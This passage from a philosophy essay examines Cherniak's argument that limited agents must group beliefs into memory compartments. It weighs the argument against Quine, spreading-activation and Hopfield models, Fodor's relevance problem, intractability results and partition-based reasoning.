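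Subject is also at best a rough guide to which beliefs an agent will need together. Smith's beliefs that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame together imply something he badly needs to know. They belong in the same group by the test of usefulness, but lighting and fire-starting are different subjects.

The step from selective recall to grouped beliefs is the weakest in the argument. The earlier steps give good reason to think that recall must be selective, but grouping beliefs by subject is only one way to make it so. Cherniak compares memory with a library. A library book stands on one shelf, but the catalogue can list it under its author, its title and several subjects. A memory that could likewise reach each belief by many routes might do much better than chance without dividing its beliefs into groups. An agent could also favour beliefs it had used often or recently, whatever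 their subject. The psychological models that Cherniak cites describe long-term memory as a network of linked items, and a network does not have to fall into separate clusters.

Cherniak's definition of a compartment still supports part of his conclusion. The definition concerns only which beliefs tend to be recalled together, so a memory has no compartments if the agent is equally likely to recall any belief with any other. But if some beliefs are useful together more often than others, an agent that recalls what it needs will also recall some beliefs together more often than others. In this weak sense, any adequate memory is compartmentalized, however it works.

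But the thin sense doesn't explain Smith's mistake. If an agent's recall always followed its present needs, it would always recall together the beliefs it needed to combine. To explain why people miss connections they need, Cherniak has to suppose that beliefs are already grouped before a question arises, and that the groups can be the wrong ones for answering it. This is plausible for human memory, but the earlier steps don't establish that every agent with a large memory must work this way.

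On Hoek's account, beliefs are organized by theme but not cut off from one another. Each belief is an answer to a question, and questions can overlap. For example, "How old are Alice and Bob?" overlaps with "How old are Bob and Carmen?", and a minimally rational person's answers must agree about Bob's age. Questions with nothing in common may still be connected through a chain of other questions. Hoek contrasts this web with theories that divide beliefs into isolated compartments, but Cherniak's compartments can have blurred edges, so they are more like this web than the contrast implies.

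The web describes how a minimally rational person's beliefs fit together. It does not include a method for searching memory, but it is a reason to doubt that arranging beliefs by theme must isolate the themes. Kipper (2024), in *Idle Questions*, objects that Hoek's theory still requires people to see too many of the consequences of their beliefs, and that it ties belief too rigidly to action. Neither objection affects this point about themes.

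### What kind of necessity

Cherniak first writes that, given the division between short-term and long-term memory and some other basic constraints, long-term memory "could not be otherwise" than organized into separately recalled groups. Near the end he allows that there might be other satisfactory ways to solve the problem of search. His argument supports only this more cautious conclusion.

Even in the stronger version, Cherniak does not claim that every rational agent must have compartments, or even two memory stores. An agent with few enough beliefs, or a fast enough search, could look through all of them, and its problems in staying rational would be very unlike ours. It would still need enough beliefs to reach the critical mass, but that minimum may be far below the number a human has.

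He also does not claim that people divide their memories in the best way, which would depend on factors such as how fast they can search. He concludes only that, given our limits, memory ought to have some compartments. He writes, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality," meaning that an act that looks irrational by itself may be one of the drawbacks of a good way of managing memory.

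Part of this conclusion holds despite the doubt about groups. Other methods of partial search have drawbacks too. A memory that favours recently used beliefs will pass over old ones that matter, and a catalogue with more headings takes more work to maintain. An agent that cannot search everything will sometimes miss something useful, whichever method it uses. But the claim that it will tend to miss connections between subjects does depend on grouping by subject.

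### Smith and the microbiologists

A memory without fixed groups could also produce Smith's lapse, though his case looks like the best evidence for compartments. Cherniak explains the lapse by saying that Smith looked under "means of illumination" when he should also have looked under "means of ignition". But Smith had asked himself how to see into the tank, and that question might have made him think of light and not fire.

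It would help to distinguish the two explanations if a friend had asked Smith whether anything he was holding could set the petrol alight. If Smith answered immediately that the match could, this would suggest that he could easily recall the two beliefs together and that his own question had failed to prompt one of them. If he struggled to answer, separate storage would be the better explanation. Most of us would probably expect him to answer immediately.

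Both explanations assume that Smith still believes, as he leans over the tank, that the match has a flame that could ignite things. On the rival reading, he thinks of the match at that moment only as a light, so his mistake comes from lacking a belief and not from the limits of recall. Cherniak replies that this reading makes people change their minds back and forth for no reason. His reply is a strong objection to the view that Smith's beliefs come and go. It is weaker against the view that Smith has the belief for one purpose and lacks it for another, because Smith then never has to change his mind. Theories of fragmented belief develop this second view.

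The penicillin case is weaker evidence. Cherniak's source for it is a 1975 letter to *Science*, and some scientists had noticed much more than clear spots. Foster and Raoult's *Early descriptions of antibiosis* reports that William Roberts, a Manchester physician, wrote in 1874 that he could hardly get bacteria to grow in a liquid where a *Penicillium* mould was flourishing. In 1875 the physicist John Tyndall exposed a hundred tubes of hay, turnip and beef infusions to the air. The bacteria died or became dormant and sank to the bottom wherever the mould grew thick. He published his results the next year, but Foster and Raoult say later scientists took no notice. They also mention that a researcher called Sturli noted in 1908 that *Penicillium* could destroy bacteria.

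Part of the problem, then, was that scientists overlooked one another's work, which the organization of one person's memory does not explain. The missing inference was also harder than Smith's. If a mould leaves a clear spot and a clear spot means that no bacteria are growing, then the mould somehow prevents their growth, but it might do so by using up their food. Alexander Fleming needed an experiment to go further. In his paper, reproduced in the National Library of Scotland's *Alexander Fleming (1881-1955)*, he reported growing the mould in broth for a week or two and finding that the broth itself could now kill many common disease-causing bacteria. Filing the clear spots as a nuisance may well have discouraged microbiologists from thinking about them, as Cherniak suggests, but they needed a new hypothesis as well as two facts they already knew.

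### The contrast with Quine's web of belief

Cherniak thought that philosophers almost universally assumed an idealized memory, and his main example was W. V. Quine. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compared science as a whole to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. He argued that our statements about the world face the test of experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". When an observation conflicts with the system, we have to change some statement, and then others logically connected with it.

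Quine thought we could keep any statement if we changed enough of the others, for instance by deciding that a conflicting observation was a hallucination, and that we might give up even a law of logic. In practice, he thought, we tend to disturb the system as little as possible.

Cherniak objects that human belief systems do not readjust like this. People may never notice that an observation contradicts a stored belief if they don't recall the belief. He describes the web of belief as "quilted" into a patchwork of fairly independent parts. In his model, Quine's believer would have all of long-term memory active at once. Cherniak also rejects a slightly more realistic believer, whose small short-term memory always receives exactly the right beliefs. Such perfect recall would require at least an exhaustive search, and a real search of memory is as uncertain as finding one's way through a maze.

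Quine might have meant only that people ought to adjust their beliefs in this way. Cherniak considers this reading in a note but thinks it fits the texts less well, because Quine wanted a naturalistic account of knowledge and later, in *Word and Object* (1960), explained the connections between sentences by conditioned response. *Two Dogmas* contains evidence for both readings. Quine writes that we "must" re-evaluate connected statements, which could be a demand, but he also appeals to our "natural tendency" to make small changes, which is a claim about what people do.

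If Quine was stating a standard, one can still object that people cannot meet it and would waste their time trying. Cherniak cites Keith Lehrer's response to the preface paradox as an example of the bad advice that can result from ignoring the limits of memory. Lehrer held that a person should not accept the statement "at least some of my beliefs are false", because it guarantees inconsistency. Cherniak agrees that it would be absurd for someone with a single belief to add that the belief is false. But a person with an enormous number of beliefs, scattered among compartments, almost certainly has inconsistent ones already. Accepting the statement does that person very little harm, and it is probably true.

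Quine's examples hint at grouping by subject. He imagines an experience that would make us stop believing there are brick houses on Elm Street, and he expects us to revise other statements about the same subject too. He does not discuss how we would recall those statements. On Cherniak's account, a person has to recall them, and might easily miss one stored under another subject, such as a plan to photograph the houses next week.

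## How a memory finds the right compartment

Someone who learns that there are no brick houses on Elm Street ought to remember her plan to photograph them, but she can't decide to remember the plan unless she is already thinking of it. Storing beliefs in groups doesn't remove this difficulty, because she would still have to choose which group to search.

### Hume's problem and the regress

Cherniak found the problem in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume had noticed that the few ideas we bring to mind when we hear a word are usually the ones we need. "Nothing is more admirable, than the readiness, with which the imagination suggests its ideas," he wrote, and he could attribute it only to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Cherniak thinks Hume overlooked how much depends on this ability, since a creature without it would have no beliefs or ideas at all.

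Cherniak treats recall as one case of the wider question of what to think about next. Any inquiry, whether a search of memory or a laboratory experiment, takes time and may turn up nothing useful. Kant called it absurd to demand proof that an inquiry will be useful before starting it, because nobody can know until it is finished. Cherniak replies that people can still make a rough estimate. For instance, they can often tell that a line of investigation is irrelevant to their current project.

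But estimating where in memory to look is also an inquiry. A person would have to use her beliefs about where useful things are likely to be. Those beliefs are mostly in long-term memory too, so she would first have to judge where to look for them. If every search needed prior reasoning about where to look, she could never begin.

Cherniak argues that some memory searches begin without reasoning, because people evolved to make certain inquiries automatically. Someone who smells smoke, for example, thinks of fire without first asking what smoke might be relevant to. Cherniak thinks natural selection also gave human memory some of its basic organization, because it would have helped people survive almost anywhere on Earth. People acquire the rest of that organization from their culture and their own habits.

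Habits stop the regress, since a person needn't decide to follow them. Cherniak concludes that "no magic homunculus is necessary", meaning we needn't imagine a little person inside the head who picks out the right beliefs. But he says little about how a present thought leads to one group of beliefs rather than another. Other researchers have described mechanisms that could do this, and some work without groups.

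### Following links through a network

In the network models of memory that Cherniak relies on, each node holds a bundle of information, and links join it to other nodes. In older theories, the links are unlabelled associations, formed when a person experiences two things together. In later theories, which researchers developed partly by modelling memory on computers, the links have labels, so one link might record that a canary is a kind of bird and another that it is yellow.

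A search starts at the node for what the person is thinking about, follows a link to another node, checks what is there, and either stops or goes on. To decide whether a canary has skin, someone might go from "canary" to "bird" and from "bird" to "animal", where the fact about skin is stored. In 1969 the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian timed people answering questions like this, and each extra link added about 75 milliseconds. But later experiments found that people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is, though both should be one link away.

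The answer is usually only a few links away, but there are many wrong paths. If every node had ten links and none led back to a node already visited, six steps could lead to any of a million nodes. At each node the person faces a milder form of Hume's problem, because she has to choose among ten links instead of two million beliefs, and the labels help. If she had to reason about each choice, the regress would start again, so she has to make most of them by habit. Smith's habits took him from "I need more light" to "match", but no further.

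### Spreading activation

Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, developed an idea of Quillian's that removes the need to choose a path. On this theory, recall works as follows:

1. What the person perceives or thinks about activates the matching nodes.
2. Activation passes from these nodes along all their links at once, and weakens as it travels.
3. If activation from several starting points reaches the same node, it adds up.
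4. When a node's total passes some threshold, its content comes to mind. The activation then fades.

Some invented numbers show how this could work for Smith. Suppose the nodes for "match" and "petrol" each start with one unit of activation, and half of a node's activation passes along each link. The belief that flames ignite petrol is linked directly to "petrol" and indirectly, through "flame", to "match". It receives 0.5 from "petrol" and 0.25 from "match", for a total of 0.75. If the threshold is 0.6, neither thought alone would bring the belief to mind, but the two together would. Now suppose Smith thinks of matches mainly as a source of light, so that only a tenth of the activation passes from "match" to "flame". The belief then receives only 0.55, so it doesn't come to mind and he looks into the tank.

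On this theory, Smith's lapse results from one weak link, with no boundary between beliefs about lighting and beliefs about starting fires. The theory also answers Hume, because nobody has to pick the relevant belief. Activation from a person's current thoughts adds up, so beliefs connected to several of those thoughts come to mind.

Spreading activation is still a partial search, because activation weakens as it spreads. Otherwise it would soon reach nearly every node, and the person would recall everything at once. Instead it mostly stays near the thoughts it started from. Beliefs with many links to one another therefore tend to come to mind together, which is all Cherniak's definition of a compartment requires.

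### A cue that acts on the whole store

A computer usually fetches an item by its address, the number of the place where it is stored. In a content-addressable memory, part of an item is enough to retrieve the rest. Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) gives the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", such a memory could return the whole reference, and an ideal one could do so even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

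Hopfield, a physicist, designed a network that works this way. Its units are either on or off, and a memory is a pattern of ons and offs across all of them. To store a pattern, the network adds one to the strength of the connection between each pair of units that are in the same state in that pattern, and subtracts one for each pair in different states. To recall a pattern, someone sets the units to an incomplete or faulty version of it. Each unit then repeatedly adds up the strengths of its connections to the units that are on, and switches on if the total is above zero and off if it is below zero.

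Suppose a network of four units has stored the pattern on, on, off, off. The connection between the first two units has strength +1, as does the connection between the last two, and the other four connections have strength −1. If only the first unit is on at the start, the second unit's total input is +1, so it switches on. The last two units have negative totals and stay off, which completes the pattern.

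Hopfield proved that a network like this must eventually stop changing. He defined a quantity, which he compared to energy in physics, that falls whenever a unit switches according to the rule. The network has only finitely many states, so the energy can't keep falling forever. The stored patterns are like the bottoms of valleys, and a cue is like a ball released on a slope, which usually rolls into the nearest valley.

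Storing another pattern changes the strengths of the same connections, and the network never examines its patterns one by one, so the number of patterns need not affect how long recall takes. In simulations with thirty units and random connection strengths, the network settled after about four updates per unit.

Cherniak's six-step argument for compartments assumes that an agent cannot search its whole long-term memory in time. In Hopfield's network, every stored pattern affects every act of recall, so the search is both exhaustive and fast. The assumption is false for a memory like this, and slow search is no reason to group its beliefs by subject. Cherniak's exception for creatures with few beliefs and a fast search might then extend to creatures with large memories, since the speed of such a network depends much less on the number of items stored.

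A neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to respond, so a brain can perform at most a few hundred sequential steps per second. That is far too few to check two million memories one by one, yet people usually recognize a familiar face within a second. Cherniak's 1988 article cites an experiment in which people saw more than 2,500 pictures, one every ten seconds, and recognized them almost perfectly an hour later. He used the result to estimate how much a person can store, and it also suggests that people can match a picture to its trace in memory without searching through the other traces.

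Cherniak took people's memory lapses as further evidence against exhaustive search, but recall can fail even when all of memory takes part. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of thirty units and started it from random states. About 85 per cent of the trials ended in a stored pattern, and about 10 per cent ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning.

### Limits that parallel access leaves in place

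Hopfield estimated that his network can hold only about 0.15 patterns per unit. With 100 units and five patterns, recall was nearly always exact. With fifteen patterns, only about half stayed close to what he had stored, and the rest changed into something quite different. If the network keeps storing patterns far beyond the limit without forgetting any, it can retrieve none of them.

At that rate, two million memories would need about 13 million units, each connected to all the others, but Cherniak estimated that a neuron in the cortex has only about 5,000 connections. Later networks hold more memories per unit. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield described one in 2016 whose capacity grows faster than the number of units, though its connections have to join more than two units at a time.

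Another solution is to divide the memory. Hopfield thought that groups of closely interconnected cells in the cortex might contain 100 to 10,000 cells. A block of 10,000 units would hold about 1,500 patterns, so some 1,300 blocks could hold two million, with less than a thousandth of the connections of the single large network. Reducing the number of connections is therefore a reason to divide a large memory even when searching it is quick. But the reduction doesn't depend on which memories go in which block, so they needn't be sorted by subject. A cue could also go to every block at once, and memories from different blocks could then be recalled together. Cherniak would not count such blocks as compartments.

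Similar memories also interfere with one another. In a network of 100 units, two random patterns differ in about fifty places. When Hopfield added a pattern that differed from a stored one in thirty places, the network usually kept both, but when they differed in only ten, it often merged them. People have a related difficulty. The psychologist John Anderson taught volunteers sentences such as "the hippie is in the park". The more facts they learned about a person or place, the longer they took to recognize any one of those facts.

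Compartments might help keep similar memories apart. A woman who knows one Anna from work and another from her choir will seldom confuse them if she thinks only of people from the choir at choir practice. This would help her however fast her memory was, so it is a different benefit from the faster search that Cherniak's argument depends on.

A cue also retrieves memories that resemble it, but a relevant belief may not resemble the question. A doctor in 1920 wondering how to treat infected wounds might have remembered bandages and antiseptics, but little in the question would have reminded him of a mould that had once spoiled a dish of bacteria.

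Short-term memory is also small, which causes trouble when the answer depends on several beliefs together. If Jones wonders whether *a* = *c*, a content-addressable memory might well give him both *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, because each shares a letter with his question. But suppose he has proved *a* = *b*, *b* = *c*, *c* = *d* and *d* = *e*, and wonders whether *a* = *e*. The question shares a letter with the first and last equations but none with the middle two. He has to recall the ends of the chain, notice *b* and *d*, and use those as new cues. At each stage he may also recall other equations that contain the same letters, and with room for about six items he can't follow them all.

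Parallel access makes it much easier to find one belief from a good cue, but to combine beliefs, an agent still has to recall the right few together. The case for selective recall is therefore stronger than it looks from Cherniak's claim about slow search. It is still an open question whether selective recall requires grouping beliefs by subject.

### Fodor's objection about relevance

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a deeper difficulty in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that some mental systems, such as early vision, are modules that each handle one kind of input and use only their own store of information. But he denied that people could decide what to believe this way, because any of a person's beliefs may turn out to be relevant to any other.

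For example, in 1976 the astronomer John Eddy used carbon from tree rings as evidence that the Sun had very few spots between 1645 and 1715. Someone who sorted beliefs by subject would probably not have put tree rings with sunspots. Connecting them requires knowing that solar activity affects how many cosmic rays reach the Earth, that cosmic rays produce a radioactive form of carbon, and that trees absorb it. As a person learns, different beliefs become relevant to one another, so sorting them in advance cannot settle which ones belong together. Cherniak reported a similar objection that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made to work in artificial intelligence. Dreyfus argued that common sense does not divide into independent zones, because there is always another area between any two.

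Fodor added that some relevant considerations are properties of a whole set of beliefs. For example, a scientist may prefer one theory because it makes her beliefs simpler overall. Even a memory that responds to every cue in parallel cannot retrieve this simplicity as an item, because none of her stored beliefs contains it.

Cherniak can accept most of this. He requires recall to do better than chance, and he expects people to miss connections between subjects. Even if any two beliefs might be relevant to each other, most useful connections could still be between beliefs on the same subject. His compartments are also looser than Fodor's modules, which cannot use outside information. A person who learns why tree rings bear on sunspots can remember the connection from then on.

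Somebody has to be the first to make each connection between distant subjects. Fodor thought that people are surprisingly good at this and that nobody could explain how. The success of science isn't conclusive evidence of such a talent, because many people may spend years looking for one connection, and we rarely hear about the connections they missed. Still, people do make some new connections, and sorting memories by subject can't be how they do it. Spreading activation explains a few of these cases. Someone thinking about cosmic rays might be reminded of both the Sun and carbon, but only if the intermediate links are already in her memory.

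### Could evolution have done the sorting?

Cherniak ends the regress by assuming that natural selection and learning can produce habits that usually lead to the right compartment. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, studied whether any process of adaptation could similarly produce rules of thumb that usually work. They examined the theory, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that people have a "toolbox" of simple rules suited to different circumstances. One such rule is to expect the more famous tennis player to win. A person also needs a way to choose the right rule for the occasion, much as they need a way to choose the right compartment.

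In this model, an environment consists of events, situations in which each event is present or absent, and actions that are satisfactory in only some situations. A rule checks for events in a fixed order and selects the action attached to the first one it finds, or a default action if it finds none. A toolbox is a set of these rules plus another rule of the same kind that decides which one to use. Its score is the proportion of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size whose score reaches a chosen minimum.

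Ten actions and five events allow about 56 million possible toolboxes. Forty events allow about 6 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of particles in the universe. Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability. If P and NP differ, no fast method is guaranteed to solve it.

They also prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when a good toolbox is certain to exist, and even when the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. Gradual change does not help because a small change in the environment can require rearranging the whole toolbox. A process that improves the toolbox step by step can get stuck with one that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. The proofs apply to learning and culture as well as to natural selection, so Cherniak can't avoid their conclusion by saying that people learn much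 of their mental organization.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, extended the result to minds made entirely of modules, each using only a small part of the available information. This version is the closest to compartments. Such minds can be hard to evolve even when their decisions are easy to compute. The paper contrasts them with an agent that always works out the best action by checking every possibility. Evolution could produce that agent's program fairly easily because it is short, but the agent would take far too long to decide anything.

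Rich and colleagues argue that luck is a poor explanation for evolution's success, just as it would be for a coin landing tails a hundred times in a row. People would also have needed the same luck again whenever their environment changed.

The result does not refute Cherniak, however. It concerns a guarantee of reaching a given score in every environment where some toolbox can reach it, even when that score is close to the best possible. Cherniak needs recall only to do better than chance, which can be easy. In the toolbox model, an agent could count how often each action is satisfactory and always take the one that most often is. It would do better than an agent that acted at random, unless all the actions were satisfactory equally often. This reply is weaker if having beliefs requires recall to be much better than chance, and Cherniak never specifies how much better it has to be.

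As with consistency checking, NP-hardness here concerns the worst case. Rich and colleagues agree that the difficulty may come from unusual environments. They conclude that the toolbox theory is incomplete, and that its supporters should identify the features of the real world that would make adaptation feasible. Cherniak's appeal to natural selection also needs an account of those features. He thought that inherited ways of organizing memory might become less useful as people moved away from hunter-gatherer life, and evolution is very unlikely to have prepared Smith's memory to deal with facts about petrol.

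Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution only partly determined people's strategies and left people able to adjust them. For memory, evolution might have supplied a simple rule for forming links, such as strengthening the link between two thoughts whenever they occur together. A person who follows this rule never compares different ways of sorting her beliefs, so she avoids the search that Rich and colleagues proved to be intractable, but she isn't guaranteed a good arrangement. The rule will work well if the things she needs to think of together have usually occurred together in the past. It will fail in a situation like Smith's, where a familiar source of light is suddenly dangerous.

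## How large compartments should be and what they cost

A person who links thoughts whenever they occur together will group her beliefs, but perhaps not in a way that serves her well. Cherniak described four ways a memory can be badly organized. If any of these problems were severe enough, what she had stored would affect her actions so little that she would not count as having beliefs.

Without compartments, every pair of beliefs is equally likely to come to mind together. With this random recall, Smith would wait more than 120,000 years for the right pair.

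If there are too many small compartments with sharp boundaries, memory becomes fragmented. Suppose Smith's knowledge of matches, flames, petrol and tanks is stored in four tiny compartments. He can recall any of these beliefs when prompted, but he rarely has two of them in mind together, so he misses useful conclusions and conflicts.

If a person has only a few large compartments, again with sharp boundaries, she may reason well inside each one. But she will seem to have a split personality, with one set of beliefs for some situations and another for the rest. Cherniak thinks the two sets could share many beliefs and still belong to different persons, if each contained far fewer conflicts and missed inferences than the two would if combined.

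The last way to fail is to group the wrong beliefs together. Someone who sorted her beliefs by the day she learned them might have groups of a sensible size, but whenever she thought of her neighbour's dog, she would also think of a tax deadline she had learned about the same day.

Cherniak measures how compartmentalized a memory is by the number of compartments and their permeability. The fragmented memory and the split one both have low permeability but differ in the number of compartments. Many small compartments would do little harm if thoughts crossed easily between them, so his advice to divide memory moderately is at least as much about permeability as about number. A memory divided along the wrong lines can match a good one on both measures.

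### How much searching the groups save

Cherniak says there is a "golden mean" for the size of compartments. If they are too large, searching one takes nearly as long as searching everything, and if they are too small, the person is likely to pick the wrong one. He gives no figures, but an invented example shows how search time changes with compartment size.

Suppose a memory holds a million items in *m* equal groups, each with a label. A person finds an item by reading labels until she reaches the right group, then searching that group. At worst this takes *m* + 1,000,000/*m* steps. With either 10 or 100,000 groups, the maximum is 100,010 steps, mostly spent searching one group in the first case and reading labels in the second. The maximum is lowest with 1,000 groups of 1,000 items, at 2,000 steps. Below 1,000 groups, adding a group shortens the search within a group by more than the one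 step needed to read the new label, and above 1,000 it shortens it by less.

The exact number of groups hardly matters. With either 500 or 2,000 groups, the search takes 2,500 steps, only a quarter more than the minimum. A memory that grew by habit could therefore be far from the best arrangement and still save nearly all the work of searching everything.

Putting groups inside groups shortens the search much further. If the million items form ten groups, each of which contains ten smaller groups, and so on down to single items, the person makes six choices among ten and needs at most 60 steps. At the 75 milliseconds per link that Collins and Quillian measured, going through all million items takes about 21 hours, 2,000 steps take two and a half minutes, and 60 steps take four and a half seconds, the only one of these times short enough to be of any use to Smith.

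But Cherniak points out that nesting only reduces the problem of group size. The person must choose correctly six times, and a mistake at the top sends her into the wrong group of 100,000 items. If she chose correctly 95 per cent of the time at each level, she would reach the right item only about 74 per cent of the time.

The example also assumes that she is looking for one item. If she needs two items from different groups, a memory with 1,000 groups takes 3,000 steps instead of 2,000. That is a small increase if she knows that she needs the second item, but Smith does not know this.

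### What the groups leave unchecked

Dividing beliefs into groups also means that checking them for consistency takes less computation, but the check misses inconsistencies between groups. Even a computer that had been running since the big bang could not have finished a truth table for 138 basic propositions. If a person sorts the propositions into six groups of 23 and checks each group separately, each table has 2²³ rows, for a total of about 50 million.

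The separate checks can find a conflict only if all the propositions involved are in the same group. The 138 propositions form 9,453 pairs, and only 1,518 of these, or 16 per cent, fall inside a group. They form 428,536 triples, of which only 10,626, or 2.5 per cent, fall inside a group. For sets of four the figure is about 0.4 per cent. Other group sizes give the following results:

| Groups | Rows to check | Time at a billion rows per second | Pairs inside a group | Triples inside a group |
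|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | about 10²⁵ years | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 69 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 37,000 years | 50% | 24% |
| 6 of 23 | 50 million | a twentieth of a second | 16% | 2.5% |
| 23 of 6 | 1,472 | under two millionths of a second | 3.6% | 0.1% |

A modern satisfiability solver could often check all 138 propositions at once, so these figures exaggerate the time saved by dividing them into groups. Separate checks still miss any conflict between groups, however fast each check is.

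The low percentages are less alarming if conflicts cluster within subjects. If the groups follow subjects, and nine-tenths of the conflicts arise within a subject, the six checks will find nine-tenths of the conflicts while covering 2.5 per cent of the triples. If the six groups cut across subjects instead, the checks might find almost none. How well the groups match the subject matter therefore makes far more difference than whether there are six or ten.

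Cherniak lists missed conflicts and missed inferences as the main cost of compartments. He quotes Herbert Simon's 1947 remark that behaviour has a "mosaic character", with each segment well organized but only weakly connected to the others. The psychologist McGuire had described "logic-tight" compartments and proposed asking people for their conflicting opinions close together, to make the barriers more permeable. Other studies suggested that authoritarian people keep beliefs apart to protect themselves from uncomfortable thoughts. Cherniak replies that any satisfactory way of searching a large memory involves some division, so it is not just a flaw that questioning could easily remove.

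### Groups that pass messages

Amir and McIlraith's *Partition-Based Logical Reasoning* showed that a set of statements can be divided without losing any conclusions. They wanted computers to reason efficiently with very large collections of everyday knowledge. Their method divides the statements into groups, called partitions, and links the groups that share vocabulary. A program reasons inside each group separately and passes a conclusion to a linked group only if the two groups share all the vocabulary in that conclusion.

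Their example is a simplified espresso machine, described in three groups of statements. In the first group, filling the machine by hand supplies water, a working pump supplies water when it is on, and either someone is filling the machine by hand or the pump is on. In the second, there is steam exactly when there is water and the boiler is working and switched on. In the third, there is always coffee or tea, and steam with either makes a hot drink. The first two groups share only the term "water", and the last two share only "steam".

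Suppose we know that the pump works and that the boiler works and is on, and we want to know whether we will get a hot drink. The program proceeds as follows:

1. In the first group, it works out that there is water whether or not someone fills the machine by hand, and passes "there is water" to the second group.
2. In the second group, it combines this with the facts about the boiler and passes "there is steam" to the third.
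3. In the third group, it concludes that there will be a hot drink, whether the machine has coffee or tea.

The program never reasons about the pump and the coffee together. A theorem that the logician William Craig proved in the 1950s explains why this can work in general. If one set of statements implies another, there is always a statement that follows from the first set, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. So anything one group can contribute to its neighbour can be sent as a message in their shared vocabulary.

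The guarantee requires that the program can find every relevant conclusion inside each group and that the links between groups don't form a loop. If they do, Amir and McIlraith remove one link and add its vocabulary to the other links in the loop, so that messages can travel through those instead.

This method would catch the conflict about the dam even if the three beliefs were in separate groups. "It is raining" would pass to the group containing "if it rains, the dam will break", and the conclusion "the dam will break" would then pass to the group containing its denial.

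The amount of computation needed to test a divided set of beliefs for consistency depends on how many propositions the groups share, the size of each group, and the pattern of links between them. For each group, the program considers every way of making the shared propositions true or false, and checks whether the rest of the group could be true in each case. Suppose six groups form a chain and each shares two propositions with the next. A group in the middle then has four shared propositions and needs 16 checks. If neighbours shared ten propositions, it would have twenty and need more than a million checks.

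People's beliefs may often suit this treatment, because many of them bear on one another only through a few others. In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) gives the example of his beliefs about the corner grocery store and about East Asian politics, which are connected only because he buys his newspaper at the store. The store matters to his view of politics only if it might be selling him a forged *New York Times*. Once he has settled that the paper is genuine, he can ignore the store when thinking about politics.

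MacCartney, McIlraith and colleagues (2003), in *Practical Partition-Based Theorem Proving for Large Knowledge Bases*, tested the method on 730 statements about spatial relationships. For most questions, message passing took one-third to two-thirds fewer reasoning steps than a program that could combine any statements. On many questions it still did worse than an older strategy that makes only inferences connected with the question. The fastest approach combined the two, using the groups to decide the order of reasoning and the older strategy to limit the inferences. In theory this combination could miss an answer, but it never did in the tests. This resembles Cherniak's trade of reliability for speed, though one small collection of statements is weak evidence that missed answers are rare in general.

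The statements came from Cyc, a store of everyday knowledge that Douglas Lenat began building in the 1980s. Cyc's engineers divide it into "microtheories", each a body of statements that rely on the same assumptions. One microtheory can contain the statement that Dracula is a vampire while another contains the statement that there are no vampires, because statements only have to be consistent within a microtheory. Microtheories also inherit statements from more general ones, so the engineers don't have to repeat basic facts about time and space in every one.

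A person whose memory was organized like Cyc's would know which beliefs belonged to fiction, so Dracula would cause no contradiction. Cherniak's compartments hide conflicts that their owner would want to remove, whereas Cyc's microtheories separate statements that don't conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Both save work by limiting what has to be considered. For example, a program answering a question about real animals can ignore the novels.

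Partition-based reasoning shows that missed connections in Cherniak's model result both from dividing memory and from beliefs in long-term memory being nearly inert. Conclusions can't pass from one group of beliefs to another while the person is thinking about something else, so they all have to go through the small short-term memory. An agent that could reason in all its groups at once would lose less by dividing its beliefs.

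Such an agent could still make Smith's mistake. When the program answers a question, it passes messages towards the group that contains the question. Smith's question is how to see into the tank, and the fact that flames ignite petrol does not help to answer it. To avoid the mistake, he would need to ask whether what he was about to do was safe.

### Whether the person or the design is rational

Cherniak concludes that global rationality requires some local irrationality. Similarly, a bank can sensibly stop checking small payments for fraud if the checks would cost more than the fraud does, even though some fraudulent payments will then get through.

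Millgram objects to arguments of this kind, which he calls hardness arguments. Their premise is that one way of thinking is too hard for us, and their conclusion is that an easier one must be rational. His main target is the philosopher Gilbert Harman, but he mentions Cherniak's book as an extended example.

He complains that the argument has no natural stopping point. Suppose John has a mental block about mathematics, can't think clearly when he is hungry, and fails his final exam. A sufficiently detailed model of John's mind would show that he could not have done better. If rationality never requires what is too hard for us, then John's wrong answers were rational, and so is everything anyone does. There would be no point in trying to become more rational, and we could not even say that we are more rational than clams.

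Cherniak does not excuse every way of managing memory. If a person's memory has one of his four kinds of bad organization, the fact that it works that way does not excuse her. His minimum standard for rationality comes from what it takes to have beliefs, so a more detailed description of her weaknesses does not lower it.

The objection is stronger against Cherniak's claim about how memory ought to be organized. That claim takes certain limits as given, especially the slowness of search, and Millgram asks why it should be those limits and not others. He imagines a high school student who is excused for failing to solve a problem because it came from a college textbook. Three months later, in college, the student is no longer excused, although his abilities haven't changed. What counts as too hard depends on the purpose of the judgment. It seems reasonable to take as given whatever Smith could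 not have changed in time. He couldn't speed up his memory at the petrol tank, but he could have learned long before to put out any flame before going near fuel.

Millgram also objects that a good memory design reflects well on its designer, if it had one, and not on the person who has the memory. An engineer who can't build a perfect device may sensibly build one that is fast and occasionally wrong. We call the engineer rational, not the device, and the device's mistakes are still mistakes. People did not design their own memories, so he says it would be confused to reason that I am rational to make these mistakes because Mother Nature would have been rational to design me to make them.

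Cherniak avoids part of this confusion, since he calls the lapses "local irrationality" and doesn't claim that they stop being mistakes. But he calls the whole arrangement rational, and his joke that he has justified the ways of "God, Nature, or natural selection and man, to Man" also gives the designer most of the credit.

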